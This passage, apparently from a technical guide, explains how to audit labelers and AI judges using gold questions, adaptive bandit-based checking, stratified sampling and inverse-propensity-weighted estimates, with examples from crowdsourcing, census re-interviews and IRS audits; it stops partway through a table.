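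These experiments all replayed answers that workers had already given. The software revealed the answers one at a time and chose which to treat as gold, so workers could not take offence at a test, learn to spot one or work harder after a warning. The datasets also lacked timestamps, so Bragg and colleagues shuffled each worker's answers and set the chance of lapsing to zero. The one-in-six schedule, which is meant to catch lapses, is therefore supported only by experiments with simulated workers.

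### Making gold questions and replacing them

Khan's team takes the answers to its gold questions from work it already trusts. A call can serve as a gold question once doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have written its transcript, its translation and the list of facts in it, so the supply of gold questions grows as they do their normal work. A developer could use the same approach to turn audited labels into gold questions for other raters. Khan's system also saves a copy of the answer when a call enters a batch and scores annotators against that copy, so a doctor who later corrects a typo doesn't change a score an annotator has already received.

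Scale AI (2019) built an automatic system for finding items to use as hidden tests when it supplied preference labels for OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes. That ruled out having several people label each item, as is usual, so trusted labelers created the hidden gold tasks instead.

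Software can also generate the test questions, a method called programmatic gold that Oleson and colleagues proposed in 2011. It can start from an item with a known answer and introduce a specific error. For a coding task, a developer might take a working function, reverse one condition, and ask which version is correct. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that this method provides more gold questions per ordinary question without raising costs. However, the generated questions test only for errors that someone thought to introduce.

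The mix of expected answers also matters. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The test items in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* were all texts that a preliminary screening had marked as almost certainly inappropriate, so they all had the same expected answer. An annotator who called everything inappropriate would have scored 100%, clearing the 95% mark, though a second annotator's answers might then have exposed the problem.

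Wrong answer keys can make accurate raters look much worse than they are. Suppose 5% of the keys for two-option questions are wrong. A rater who is right 95% of the time will then appear to err on 9.5% of test questions, and the chance of four or more apparent errors in 20 rises from 1.6% to about 12%. Appen lets contributors contest a question, and it pauses the whole job if too many people miss and contest its questions. According to Appen's guide to test questions, correcting or disabling a faulty question also updates the scores of those who failed it, and they can return to work. In a newer tool, Appen notifies the job's manager when someone falls below the threshold and lets the manager decide whether to remove them, partly because the question itself may be wrong.

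Raters who see the same gold questions repeatedly, or who compare notes, can learn to recognise them and answer only those carefully. One defence is to keep adding new questions. Appen shows each gold question to a contributor only once and recommends 50–100 gold questions per job. If one question in five is gold, a contributor runs out of them after 200–400 real items. The manager must then add more, stop the contributor or let the work continue untested.

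A larger pool of gold questions also makes it harder for raters to identify them by comparing notes. If two accounts each receive 20 gold questions from a pool of 100, they will have about four in common, but with a pool of 1,000 they will usually have none. Shared items reveal themselves as gold questions only if ordinary items never go to more than one rater, so sending some ordinary items to a second rater helps hide the gold ones. Gold questions should also look like the other items in the queue and arrive at irregular intervals.

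### Telling raters how they did

A visible gold question looks like ordinary work until the rater submits an answer. The rater then sees the correct answer and a score. This trains raters as well as testing them, but each use reveals one of the developer's gold questions.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this at Amazon with workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. A score from 0 to 100 measured how closely the boxes matched the correct ones. With ordinary pay and no feedback, workers averaged 73.7. Of five common remedies, including paying per face and splitting photographs into smaller tasks, only visible gold raised the score, to 75.5.

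They then compared three schedules. The first put all the visible gold at the start, and the second made one question in five gold throughout. The third followed the Fibonacci sequence for the first 50 tasks, with gold at the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 13th and so on, then dropped to one in 20. Average scores were almost identical, at 75.5, 75.5 and 75.7. Quality declined over time when all the gold came at the start, but held steady under the other two schedules. In 100 tasks, the Fibonacci schedule used 11 gold questions and the regular one used 20. Over 1,000 tasks, the figures would be about 55 and 200.

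This is the best evidence here from people who could respond to the tests, and it supports the pattern of frequent early tests followed by occasional ones that Bragg and colleagues found in simulation. A final version, which reached 79.3, added another gold question immediately after each failure and blocked workers after three failures in a row if their average was also too low. It also introduced bonuses and a banner showing each worker's current standing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tests. All the workers had already passed Amazon's own screening, which probably left few truly careless ones to catch.

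When contributors miss a test question, Appen's system normally shows them the answer and a written explanation. A manager who suspects that contributors are sharing answers can hide both, so contributors never learn that the item was a test. Showing this feedback on early test questions and hiding it on later ones would teach new raters without exposing the questions meant to catch lapses.

### Gold for preference labels

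*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no true labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two reasonable essays on the history of the bed. If careful raters would split 60–40 on such a pair, and a rater was equally likely beforehand to be careful or guessing, then picking the less popular essay makes the rater only 1.25 times as likely to be guessing as careful. If 95% of careful raters would agree, picking the less popular answer makes the rater ten times as likely to be guessing as careful.

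Their analysis of how to pay annotators leads to two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, and the question should have the same format as the normal ones. To find such questions, they run a reward model over the unlabeled pairs. The model estimates the probability p that the first answer is better, and the pair's certainty is 2 × |p − ½|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete confidence. The most certain pairs become candidates, and human experts can remove any that look doubtful. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched more than 90% of the recorded labels for the most certain tenth of pairs. That is accurate enough for a shortlist, but without expert review, an error rate of several percent in the answer keys would cause many false alarms.

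The experiment used 90 annotators from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each chose the safer of two answers on nine items, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus by getting both right. Half received gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other half received the same two items with an added instruction, such as a request to select the first answer.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on other items, if at least one was wrong | Difference |
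|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. But each annotator answered only seven other items, so the 4.1-point advantage amounts to less than a third of one item per person. A flaw in the comparison could also have favoured the realistic questions. The instructed answer was random and in at least one case was the more harmful response, so a conscientious annotator who kept to the main task of choosing the safer answer would have failed the check. A wider gap between those who pass and those who fail mainly shows that the test sorts people better, though Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that realistic gold questions may encourage more careful work.

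Using only the clearest pairs as gold questions makes careless raters harder to catch, because they find those pairs easy too. Suppose a careless source errs on 30% of all items but only 10% of the clearest ones, and an ordinary source errs on 1% of the clearest ones. With 20 gold questions, flagging any source that misses at least two would catch about 61% of careless sources, compared with 89% for 20 random audits at nearly the same false alarm rate. The seven other items in the experiment were also fairly clear-cut, so we can't tell from it how well gold questions predict performance on close calls. A rater who secretly pastes every question into a chatbot might even do better than an honest one, because the selection favours pairs that an AI model finds obvious.

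Some developers pay experts to settle the harder items. *MENLO* (2025), a study of the quality of AI responses in 47 languages, compared outside vendors' work with expert gold labels and compiled a separate quality report for each vendor. Expert answers become more expensive as tasks get harder. Scale AI said in July 2025 that it had invested in "autoraters," AI agents that check the quality of human work, because PhD-level data was becoming more difficult.

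## Moving checks toward the sources that look worst

Bragg and colleagues' schedule decides when to test a rater mainly from that rater's own record. When the total number of checks is fixed, the developer must also choose between sources, because each check on one leaves fewer for the others. Statisticians treat this as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Here each source is an arm, and each check is a pull that returns 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average of the pulls estimates the source's error rate. The gambler wants to win money while learning, but a developer sorting good sources from bad cares only about the final verdicts. This version of the problem is called pure exploration.

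### Contests and exams

A developer could look for the single worst source, the worst k sources, or every source above some error rate. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) likens selecting a fixed number of arms (here, sources) to a contest, and selecting arms by a threshold to an exam.

A contest works badly in the invented example. The eight careless sources all err on 30% of their labels, so there is no single worst source, and looking for one would mean using checks to separate sources with the same error rate. Finding the worst eight is fairly easy, but the developer would have to know that there are eight. Finding the worst ten is harder, because it means distinguishing the adversarial sources, which err on 7% of labels, from the ordinary ones, which err on 5%. An exam with a threshold of 15% avoids these problems. It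 also fits the decision better, since a developer usually wants to drop every source whose labels aren't worth their price, however many there are.

### Why close calls are expensive

After n random checks, the estimated error rate typically misses the true rate q by about √(q(1 − q)/n). To place a source on the right side of a threshold, this error has to be small compared with the distance Δ between q and the threshold. For a 95% confidence interval that just reaches the threshold, the developer needs roughly

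n = 3.84 × q(1 − q)/Δ².

| True error rate | Distance from a 15% threshold | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 18 |
| 30% | 15 points | 36 |
| 20% | 5 points | 246 |
| 16% | 1 point | about 5,200 |

The distance is squared because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of checks, so halving the distance quadruples the number of checks needed. A source at 16% delivers only 1,000 labels, and auditing all of them would take fewer checks than the calculation calls for. It would also be pointless, since a source at 16% is hardly worse than one at 14%.

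Locatelli and colleagues define H as the sum of 1/Δ² over all the sources. With a budget of T checks, the lowest achievable probability of misclassifying any source falls roughly as exp(−cT/H), where c is a constant. Even a method that knew every source's distance from the threshold in advance could improve only the constant. In the example, H is about 9,700 for a threshold of 15% and about 920,000 for a threshold of 6%, which would separate the adversarial sources from the ordinary ones. The second task is therefore about 95 times as hard, and ordering the random checks more cleverly won't make up the difference. The theorem's constants are too loose to support more than this comparison. With 2,000 checks and 100 sources, its guarantee doesn't rule out a mistake even at the 15% threshold.

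### Choosing the next source to check

The simplest adaptive method is successive elimination, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour analysed in 2006. Adapted to a threshold, it has three steps:

1. Check one label from every source still in doubt.
2. Update each source's confidence interval, the range of error rates that its results leave plausible.
3. Clear any source whose whole interval lies below the threshold, flag any whose whole interval lies above it, and repeat with the rest.

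Clear cases drop out early, which leaves more checks for the doubtful ones. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look at the data. If the developer looks after every check, it has many chances to be misled by a run of bad luck, so it needs a wider interval that holds for all the looks at once. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives about ±19 percentage points after 100 checks, compared with about ±14 for a standard interval designed for one planned look. Both intervals are cautious because they have to hold for any error rate.

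Successive elimination runs until every source is settled, which may exceed the budget. Locatelli and colleagues' rule can stop at any time. It checks each source once, then always picks the source with the lowest score

√n × (|q̂ − τ| + ε),

where n is the number of checks so far, q̂ is the estimated error rate, τ is the threshold, and ε is a margin within which mistakes don't matter. A low score means that the source has had few checks, looks close to the threshold, or both. Here is the rule with a threshold of 15% and a margin of 3 points:

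| Source | Checks | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.58 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 15% | 0.13 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.57 |
| D | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.51 |

The next check goes to B. Source C looks the worst, but the rule ranks D above it because D's estimate is closer to the threshold, even though D has had four times as many checks. If B's estimate stayed at exactly 15%, B would get more than 260 further checks before D got another one. A developer would probably want to cap the checks on any one source.

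This happens partly because Locatelli and colleagues count one misclassified source as a total failure. With 100 sources, the number of mistakes is usually a more sensible measure. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm designed to minimise the expected number of misclassified sources. By that measure, a source too close to the threshold to classify reliably adds at most one mistake, and the checks may do more good on other sources.

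### The example in two rounds

Reviewers often work in batches, so a developer may not be able to choose each check separately. Two rounds capture much of the benefit:

1. Audit ten random labels from every source, which uses 1,000 checks.
2. Clear the sources with no errors and flag those with four or more.
3. Audit 23 more labels from each of the others, and flag any source with at least six errors in its 33 checks.

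On average, 42 sources reach the second round. About 36 of them are ordinary, five are careless and one is adversarial.

| Plan | Total checks | Chance of flagging a careless source | Chance of flagging an adversarial source | Expected false alarms among 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, 20 each, flag at 4 errors | 2,000 | 89% | 4.7% | 1.4 |
| Two rounds | about 1,970 | 94% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Even split, 31 each, flag at 6 errors | 3,100 | 94% | 1.9% | 0.4 |

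An even split would need about 3,100 checks to do as well as the two rounds with fewer than 2,000. Wald's sequential test needs even fewer, but reviewers have to wait for each result before they know whether to continue. Two rounds don't help with the adversarial sources, because nearly half the time an adversarial source gets ten clean checks in the first round and is cleared.

The two-round plan also finds few extra wrong labels, about 148 in total compared with 141 for the even split, because most of the extra checks go to ordinary sources that had one or two unlucky results. A developer that mainly wants to repair labels would do better to spend all of its second 1,000 checks on sources with at least three errors in the first ten. There would be about six such sources, five of them careless, and the total would rise to roughly 325 wrong labels. Checking the doubtful sources is still better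 for deciding whom to keep.

### Choosing the item as well as the source

Some items need more checking than others, whoever labeled them. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2015) check items by requesting more labels. They study which item to relabel and which worker to ask, to get as many final labels right as possible.

They start with a small example in which all the workers are equally reliable. Item 1 has two positive labels, item 2 has one positive and one negative, and item 3 has one positive. There is money for one more label. If every split of opinion among workers was equally plausible at the start, the chance that the current majority label is correct is 87.5% for item 1, 50% for item 2 and 75% for item 3. Another label for item 3 has a two-thirds chance of being positive, which would raise the figure to 87.5%,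 and a one-third chance of being negative, which would lower it to 50%, so the expected gain is zero. The expected gain for item 1 is also zero. For item 2, either label would raise the figure to 68.75%, so item 2 should get the label.

Always choosing the largest expected gain is called the knowledge-gradient policy. Once it has broken all the ties between labels, no single label can overturn any majority, so every expected gain is zero. If the policy takes the first item on the list when gains are equal, it then spends the rest of the budget on that item, however large the budget is. To fix this, Chen and colleagues rank items by the better of the two possible outcomes instead of the average. In the example this gives 0.19 for item 2, 0.13 for item 3 and 0.06 for item 1. An item's value shrinks as it gets more labels but never reaches zero, so every item keeps getting labels, and accuracy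 approaches 100% as the budget grows.

A plan for checking sources can fail in the same way. After a source passes ten audits, one bad label wouldn't change the verdict on it, so a policy based only on the next check's effect would assign no value to checking it again.

To include workers, Chen and colleagues give each one a reliability between 0 and 1, the chance of agreeing with a fully reliable worker. A worker at 0.5 is guessing. A worker at 0 always gives the opposite answer, and those answers are as informative as a perfect worker's once the developer knows to reverse them. The policy then picks the most promising pair of item and worker. It assumes a worker's reliability is the same on every item, so it cannot represent a source that lies about only one subject.

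Computing the best policy is impractical for large problems, so it is hard to know how far a simpler policy falls short of it. *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives a computable upper limit on how well any policy can perform when workers are equally skilled. The paper's simpler policy, which scores each task separately, came close to optimal in numerical tests.

### Choosing between AI systems with few human audits

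A developer may also want to find the best of several AI labelers or chatbots. An AI judge can score every output cheaply, and people can audit a few of the scores. Ao and colleagues show why the judge alone isn't enough. Suppose it gives two systems identical scores, half of them 0 and half of them 1. For the first system, the true quality is 0.2 when the judge gives a 0 and 1.0 when it gives a 1, an average of 0.6. For the second, the true values are 0 and 0.8, an average of 0.4. Because the judge scores both systems the same way, collecting more of its scores wouldn't show which system is better.

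The method compares the current leader with its strongest rival. To estimate each system's quality, it takes the judge's scores and adds the average correction from human audits, adjusted for how likely each output was to be audited. It stops when the leader's confidence interval lies entirely above all the others.

Ao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems with true success rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. A judge's score cost 1 unit and a human audit cost 20. Auditing everything cost 10,500 units, auditing a fixed 10% of outputs cost 1,603, and an adaptive rule cost 1,442, which is 10% less than the fixed rate. With no audits, the method never identified the best system. They blame the judge's bias, but the simulated judge overrated all four systems by the same amount, which should have left their order intact. The failure more likely reflects how the method behaves without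 audits, so the argument about identical scores is better evidence against relying on a judge alone.

A different adaptive rule saved much more. It uses Neyman allocation, auditing each output with a probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar outputs. In a separate comparison, this rule cost 48–50% less than auditing a fixed 10% of outputs. At the start there is little data on where the judge errs, so Ao and colleagues recommend beginning with uniform audits.

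The same team followed these January 2026 results with a longer paper in March, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It describes the January paper as a preliminary conference version, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. The longer paper adds tests with real AI models. On a task of classifying customer support tickets, the method found the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by about 90%.

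A later revision suggests that such savings come mostly from skipping irrelevant items and only a little from adapting. Ao and colleagues compared four combinations of model and prompt on 385 banking queries, where one human label per query was enough to mark all four answers. With random sampling, they needed an average of 222 labels to find a combination within one percentage point of the best. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the queries, so labeling those couldn't change the ranking. Sampling only from the other 47 reduced the number of labels to 28, and an adaptive rule reduced it to 24. Skipping queries on which all the AI labelers agree works for ranking them but not for measuring their error rates, since all four could give the same wrong answer.

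### When unlike groups share one rule

Adaptive methods often use a warning sign, such as unusual speed or low confidence, to decide what to check. The same sign can mean different things in different kinds of work. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, studied this with AI-written answers to programming and mathematics problems. Each answer had an uncertainty score, and the budget was too small to verify them all. One policy applied a single threshold to every answer. Another also used a single rule but adjusted it as results came in. A third divided the answers into four groups by expected checking cost and gave each group its own threshold, without any learning.

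On programming problems answered by LLaMA3-8B, with a budget of 10%, 71% of checks found an error under the single threshold, 69% under the learning policy and 88% under the separate thresholds. But on mathematics problems answered by Qwen3-8B, only 32% of checks found an error under the separate thresholds, compared with 52% under the single one. Separate thresholds help only if the groups differ in how informative the score is or how common errors are, and if the chosen grouping captures that difference; dividing the answers at random made the results worse.

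Yang tries both approaches on an early sample and uses separate thresholds only if they do at least as well there and the groups clearly differ. At a budget of 20%, this kept most of the gain on the programming problems and matched the single threshold on Qwen3's mathematics. Yang chose which answers to check, not which sources, but a developer with raters in several languages faces a similar problem. Very fast work might be a good sign of guessing on long essays but mean nothing on one-line answers.

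### Re-interviewing survey respondents

Survey organisations have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because some interviewers invent their data. They usually check by contacting the household again and asking a few of the same questions. Li, Brick and colleagues (2011), in *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program*, examined these re-interviews in the US Current Population Survey. Between January 2004 and June 2006, some 45,000 random re-interviews led to only 43 confirmed cases of falsification, or about one in a thousand. At that rate, 20 random checks on an interviewer would find nothing 98% of the time.

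In the 1990s, the Census Bureau and others began trying focused re-interviews, which targeted interviewers with unusual records, such as many short interviews, many households without a telephone number or many addresses marked as ineligible. According to Li and colleagues, this work concluded that focused re-interviews appeared to detect falsification at a higher rate than random ones. They also warn that studies in this field usually covered small groups of known or suspected falsifiers over short periods. A higher detection rate also doesn't measure how many falsifiers with ordinary-looking records the focused checks missed.

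In a study of 205 confirmed cases, falsified interviews hardly clustered by interviewer, so catching someone once was a weak guide to the rest of their work. This earlier finding is a problem for any method that treats each source as an arm with a fixed error rate. Li and colleagues therefore propose targeting interviews instead of interviewers. Their statistical model predicts falsification from details such as an interview's length and timing and the interviewer's experience. For a household in its last month of the survey, the predicted chance of confirmed or suspected falsification is about 2% if a less experienced interviewer, working outside the scheduled week, recorded that no interview took place. The chance is under 0.1% for a longer telephone interview by an experienced interviewer in the scheduled week. The model ranks a falsified case above an honest one about 72% of the time,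 but that figure comes from the data used to build the model and would probably be lower on new interviews.

For the 2020 census, software examined every census taker's work for unusual patterns, which the Census Bureau (2020) calls analytic selection. If the software selected none of a census taker's cases for review, that indicated "nothing was out of the ordinary about their work characteristics." A census taker who invented ordinary-looking answers would pass this screening.

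### Sources that change

The bandit methods above assume that a source's error rate stays the same while the developer is learning about it. This is a safe assumption if all the labels have already arrived, because the developer can draw both rounds of checks from the whole batch and nothing the source does afterwards can affect the result. It is less safe when the developer checks work as it comes in, because the source's error rate can change between rounds.

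Suppose a source errs on 5% of its first 200 labels and 30% of the remaining 800, because it grew tired or behaved well only until it was trusted. If the developer draws the first round of checks from the first 200 labels, the developer has a 60% chance of finding no errors and never checking the source again. Overall, the two-round plan flags this source only 35% of the time, compared with 78% for twenty checks spread evenly over all 1,000 labels.

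A more general reason for caution comes from *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2018), which studies the search for the best arm when an adversary may control the results. Choosing arms at random achieves the optimal error rate against such an adversary. Adaptive methods do better when the results are ordinary random draws, but no method can be optimal in both situations. The paper's compromise is an algorithm that withstands an adversary and, on ordinary problems, comes close to the best that such a robust method can achieve. A developer can make a similar compromise by reserving part of the budget for random checks on every source, including those it has already cleared.

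## Why some checks must stay random

Random checks on cleared sources protect against an adversary, but a developer needs them even if nobody is hostile. Without them, the developer can't tell how many of its labels are wrong and will miss any fault it had no reason to look for.

Suppose the developer in the invented example suspects the eight careless sources, perhaps because they work unusually fast. It audits 135 labels from each of them and 10 from each of the other 92 sources, using all 2,000 checks. It would typically find 324 wrong labels among the suspects' 1,080 and 46 among the other 920. That is 370 in total, far more than the 141 that purely random audits would find. But the audited labels would have an error rate of 18.5%, when the true rate is 7%, because the suspects supplied 8% of the labels and received 54% of the audits.

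If the developer had audited only the suspects, it would never have seen a label from either adversarial source, however many audits it paid for. It would also have missed an ambiguous instruction that led ordinary raters to mislabel the same kind of question. Software that predicts errors from past audits has a similar weakness, because it learns only about the faults those audits found. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn of this when developers mostly audit the answers an AI model was unsure about, because the model's confident mistakes are then underrepresented.

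### Weighting each result by its chance of being checked

The developer can correct the 18.5% figure because it knows how likely it was to audit each label. A suspect's label had a 13.5% chance, so each one audited stands for about 7.4 labels. A label from any other source had a 1% chance and stands for 100. The estimated number of wrong labels is

324/0.135 + 46/0.01 = 2,400 + 4,600 = 7,000,

or 7% of the 100,000 labels.

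This method is inverse-propensity weighting, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. For N labels, let yᵢ be 1 if label i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let pᵢ be its probability of being audited, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the developer audits it and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

(1/N) Σ Rᵢyᵢ/pᵢ.

Since Rᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the average value of Rᵢ/pᵢ is 1. Each label therefore contributes yᵢ on average, and the estimate averages out to the true error rate. This holds whether or not the developer's suspicions were justified, provided every pᵢ is known and greater than zero. A rule that always checks the source with the best score, as many bandit rules do, gives labels from all other sources zero probability of being checked at that moment, and weighting can't correct for labels that the developer could never have drawn.

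Small probabilities cause trouble too. If the developer decides on each label independently, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) Σ yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ.

Each wrong label adds about 6 to the sum if its chance of being audited is 13.5%, 99 if the chance is 1%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. If the developer audits only one label from each of the 92 other sources, it will find four or five errors on average, and each will add a percentage point to the estimated error rate. The 95% margin of error is then about ±4 points, compared with ±1.3 points when it audits ten labels from each source.

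### Using cheap predictions as a baseline

An AI model can predict, for every label, the probability mᵢ that it is wrong. The developer can start from the average prediction and use audits only to correct it:

(1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/pᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)].

Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small labeled sample to correct a large set of predictions in much the same way. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because Rᵢ/pᵢ still averages 1 and the two mᵢ terms cancel. This requires that the prediction for a label not use that label's own audit result. A developer can ensure this by splitting the labels into groups and predicting each group's errors with a model fitted to the others.

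The variance now depends on the squared error of the prediction, (yᵢ − mᵢ)². Suppose a model flags 80% of the wrong labels from the 92 other sources and 2% of the right ones. About 68% of the flagged labels are then wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. Setting mᵢ to 0.68 for flagged labels and 0.01 for the rest roughly halves the variance, so 920 audits give about as much precision as 1,900 would without the model.

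Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. *Don't Match the Noise* (Farahi and Vashistha, 2026) simulates a related problem, measuring how far apart two sets of numbers are when one set contains measurement errors. The noisy numbers alone gave a precise but biased answer, while the audited numbers alone gave an unbiased but much less precise one. Combining the two worked best when the noise was moderate. Once the noise was about as large as the natural variation in the numbers, the audits alone worked better.

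### Correcting an AI judge

Developers often correct for an AI judge's errors using just two rates, which they measure once on a hand-labeled sample: the share s of right answers that the judge accepts and the share α of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share θ of all answers are right, the judge accepts a share q = sθ + α(1 − θ) of all answers, so the developer can recover θ as (q − α)/(s − α).

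This correction fails if the judge's error rates change with the material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) tested it on four partly simulated AI agents. The judge's accuracy depended on the kind of work record, and the agents produced different mixes of records. The corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points on average. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. Random human audits combined with the augmented estimator kept the bias below 0.3 points, and 94–95% of the intervals contained the true rate.

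A developer could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of record, but this requires many labels. In a second simulation with 48 kinds of record, that approach was off by 7.7 points on average after 4,800 hand labels. Auditing a random 12% of the records being evaluated cut the error to about 2 points. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many records that 12% represents, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels. They also used partly simulated data and have not yet run the method with live AI judges.

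An accurate judge can also be of little use for this correction. If most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be correct, but s and α will be close together, and dividing by their small difference magnifies every sampling error. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and calculated how many human labels each correction would need to match the precision of a plain random audit. Only six of the 56 pairings needed fewer labels than the audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

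### Dividing random checks among groups

Random checks don't have to be spread evenly. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the labels into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It then averages the groups' error rates, weighting each by the group's share of all labels. If group j has a share πⱼ of the labels, a standard deviation Sⱼ and nⱼ checks, the variance of the overall estimate is roughly

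Σ πⱼ²Sⱼ²/nⱼ.

For labels that are either right or wrong, Sⱼ is √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)), where qⱼ is the group's error rate. It is largest when half the labels are wrong. One more check in group j reduces the variance by about πⱼ²Sⱼ²/nⱼ². The best division makes this reduction equal in every group, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving a check from one group to another. That gives

nⱼ = B × πⱼSⱼ / Σ πₖSₖ,

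where B is the total number of checks. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It assigns checks in proportion to a group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. If checks also differ in price, the developer should divide each group's share by the square root of the price, so a group whose audits cost four times as much gets half as many.

In the invented example, the standard deviation is 0.46 for the careless sources and 0.22 for the rest. Neyman allocation therefore assigns 308 of the 2,000 checks to the careless sources, compared with 160 under allocation by group size alone. This only narrows the margin of error from ±1.08 to ±1.04 points.

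Choi and colleagues found a similarly small gain on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5 had answered 8,000 questions with a true accuracy of 80.5% and given its confidence in each answer. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of each kind. The model's confidence didn't have to match its real accuracy, because they used it only to form the groups.

| How 200 human labels were divided | Typical error of the accuracy estimate |
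|---|---|
| Equally among the groups | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 points |
| By Neyman allocation, with the true standard deviations known | 2.41 points |

The equal split did badly because most answers fell into a few confidence groups, and it used many of the labels on groups that hardly affected the total. It would need about three and a half times as many labels to match the proportional split. Drawing 200 answers at random, regardless of confidence, would give an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than using no groups.

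Neyman allocation is more useful when groups differ sharply, as in the judge comparison by Ao and colleagues, where it roughly halved audit costs. But a developer must first estimate each group's standard deviation from an initial round of checks. In one of the simulations by Ameur and colleagues, a two-round version was no better than uniform auditing with 20,000 records, and it reduced the variance by only about 5% with 500,000. Proportional allocation is therefore a sensible default for estimating an overall error rate.

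### When past results choose the next checks

Past errors can be a poor guide to where new ones will appear. Gupta (2026) tested this in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, using 4,000 artificial records, each with a low-cost prediction, to estimate how much more customers would value one product change than another. In one scenario, the true difference moved from 0.0065 to −0.104 while the records and predictions stayed the same, so they gave no sign of the shift. All the methods in the table used inverse-propensity weighting and an average of 100 audits.

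| How the audits were chosen | Typical error | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by past errors | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
| A mix designed to withstand shifts | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Sampling guided by past errors would have needed roughly a third more audits to match the precision of uniform sampling. Weighting kept its estimate unbiased but couldn't prevent this loss, presumably because many of the new errors were in records that were unlikely to be checked. Gupta built the scenario to be difficult, so it shows that such a loss is possible but not how often it happens.

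An adaptive plan's rule for when to stop checking can also distort an estimate. Under the earlier two-round plan, a source with no errors in its first ten checks gets no more, so its recorded error rate stays at zero. A source with one unlucky error gets 23 more checks, which usually bring its recorded rate back down. On average, an ordinary source with a true error rate of 5% would have a recorded rate of about 2.9%.

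The simplest remedy is to estimate the overall error rate from the first round alone, because the developer fixed its size in advance. In the example, those 1,000 checks give a margin of error of about ±1.6 percentage points. Choi and colleagues describe a way to use both rounds. The developer draws a second random sample from the unchecked part of every group, uses it to estimate the errors there, and adds the errors found in the first round. This works only if the second round includes every group, even those where the first round found no errors.

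Looking at the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, an ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after each of 3,000 records, contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of runs. Wider intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5% of runs.

### The tax agency's two kinds of audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long conducted both random and targeted audits. Its research program drew a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. Operational audits target returns that look likely to be wrong, and the IRS left them out of that estimate.

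Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to see whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the outcomes were already known. Each simulated year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it learned the results a year later. Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, has five steps:

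1. A model predicts how much unreported tax each return hides.
2. The method audits the returns with the highest predictions, using up to 80% of the budget in the versions that did best.
3. It sorts the remaining returns into bins by predicted amount.
4. It draws the other audits at random, favoring the high-risk bins but keeping a minimum probability for every bin.
5. It estimates the total by inverse-propensity weighting. Returns that it was certain to audit count once.

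The table compares this method with simpler ones. The typical error combines bias with random variation. An audit "changed nothing" if it led to an adjustment of less than $200.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Typical error of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
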